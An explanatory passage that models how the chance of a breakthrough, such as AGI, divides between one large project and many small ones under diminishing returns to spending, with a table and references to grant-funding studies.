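Suppose one project spends half of a field's budget and 100 others share the rest equally. If a project's chance of making the breakthrough first is proportional to its spending, the large project has a 50 per cent chance and each small one has 0.5 per cent. Proportionality is a natural starting point because, in Benjamin Jones's model, the rate of progress at first rises in proportion to the budget, although each advance can make the next one harder.

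The split changes when returns diminish. If a project with budget x makes progress in proportion to x^b, its chance of being first is its own x^b divided by the sum of x^b for all projects. When b is 1, doubling a budget doubles a project's rate of progress. When b is 0.5, it raises that rate by only 41 per cent. Counting each small budget as 1 and the large one as 100 gives these chances:

| b | Large project | Each small project | All 100 small projects together |
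|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% | 0.09% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 0.76% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.91% | 91% |

With b at 0.5, the breakthrough will very probably come from a small project, but the large project is ten times as likely to make it as any particular small one. The small projects are still the better investment, because each has ten times the large project's chance of success per dollar.

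Azoulay and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent more funding yields 4.4 per cent more patents. This corresponds to b of about 0.44, which would give the large project a 7 per cent chance. But their estimate is for patents across whole fields of medicine. Nobody has measured b for breakthroughs by individual AI projects, and it could be above 1 if success depends on very large training runs.

The formula also shows how more money can bring more breakthroughs without helping any one project. With b at 0.5, doubling all the budgets makes the breakthrough arrive 1.41 times as fast on average, but each project's chance of being first stays the same. If only one small project doubles its budget, its chance rises from 0.91 to 1.28 per cent.

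A minimum cost would change the result. If the breakthrough costs at least ten times a small project's budget, none of the 100 small projects can succeed, whatever the value of b. The grant studies can't rule out such a minimum for AGI, because they measure the effect of giving a firm $150,000 or a field of medicine an extra few million dollars. None compares projects that spend $5 million with projects that spend $50 billion.

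The small projects' combined chance also depends on how different their ideas are. Suppose the 100 projects work on only ten ideas, and additional teams on the same idea add nothing. With b at 0.5, the large project's chance returns to 50 per cent and each small project's falls to 0.5 per cent, the same as when chances were proportional to spending.

A rich organisation can also avoid diminishing returns by dividing its money. If the large project split into 100 independent teams, each with its own idea and a small project's budget, its total chance would be 50 per cent even if b were 0.5. It would have to give those teams real freedom, which may be difficult. Wu and colleagues found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams.
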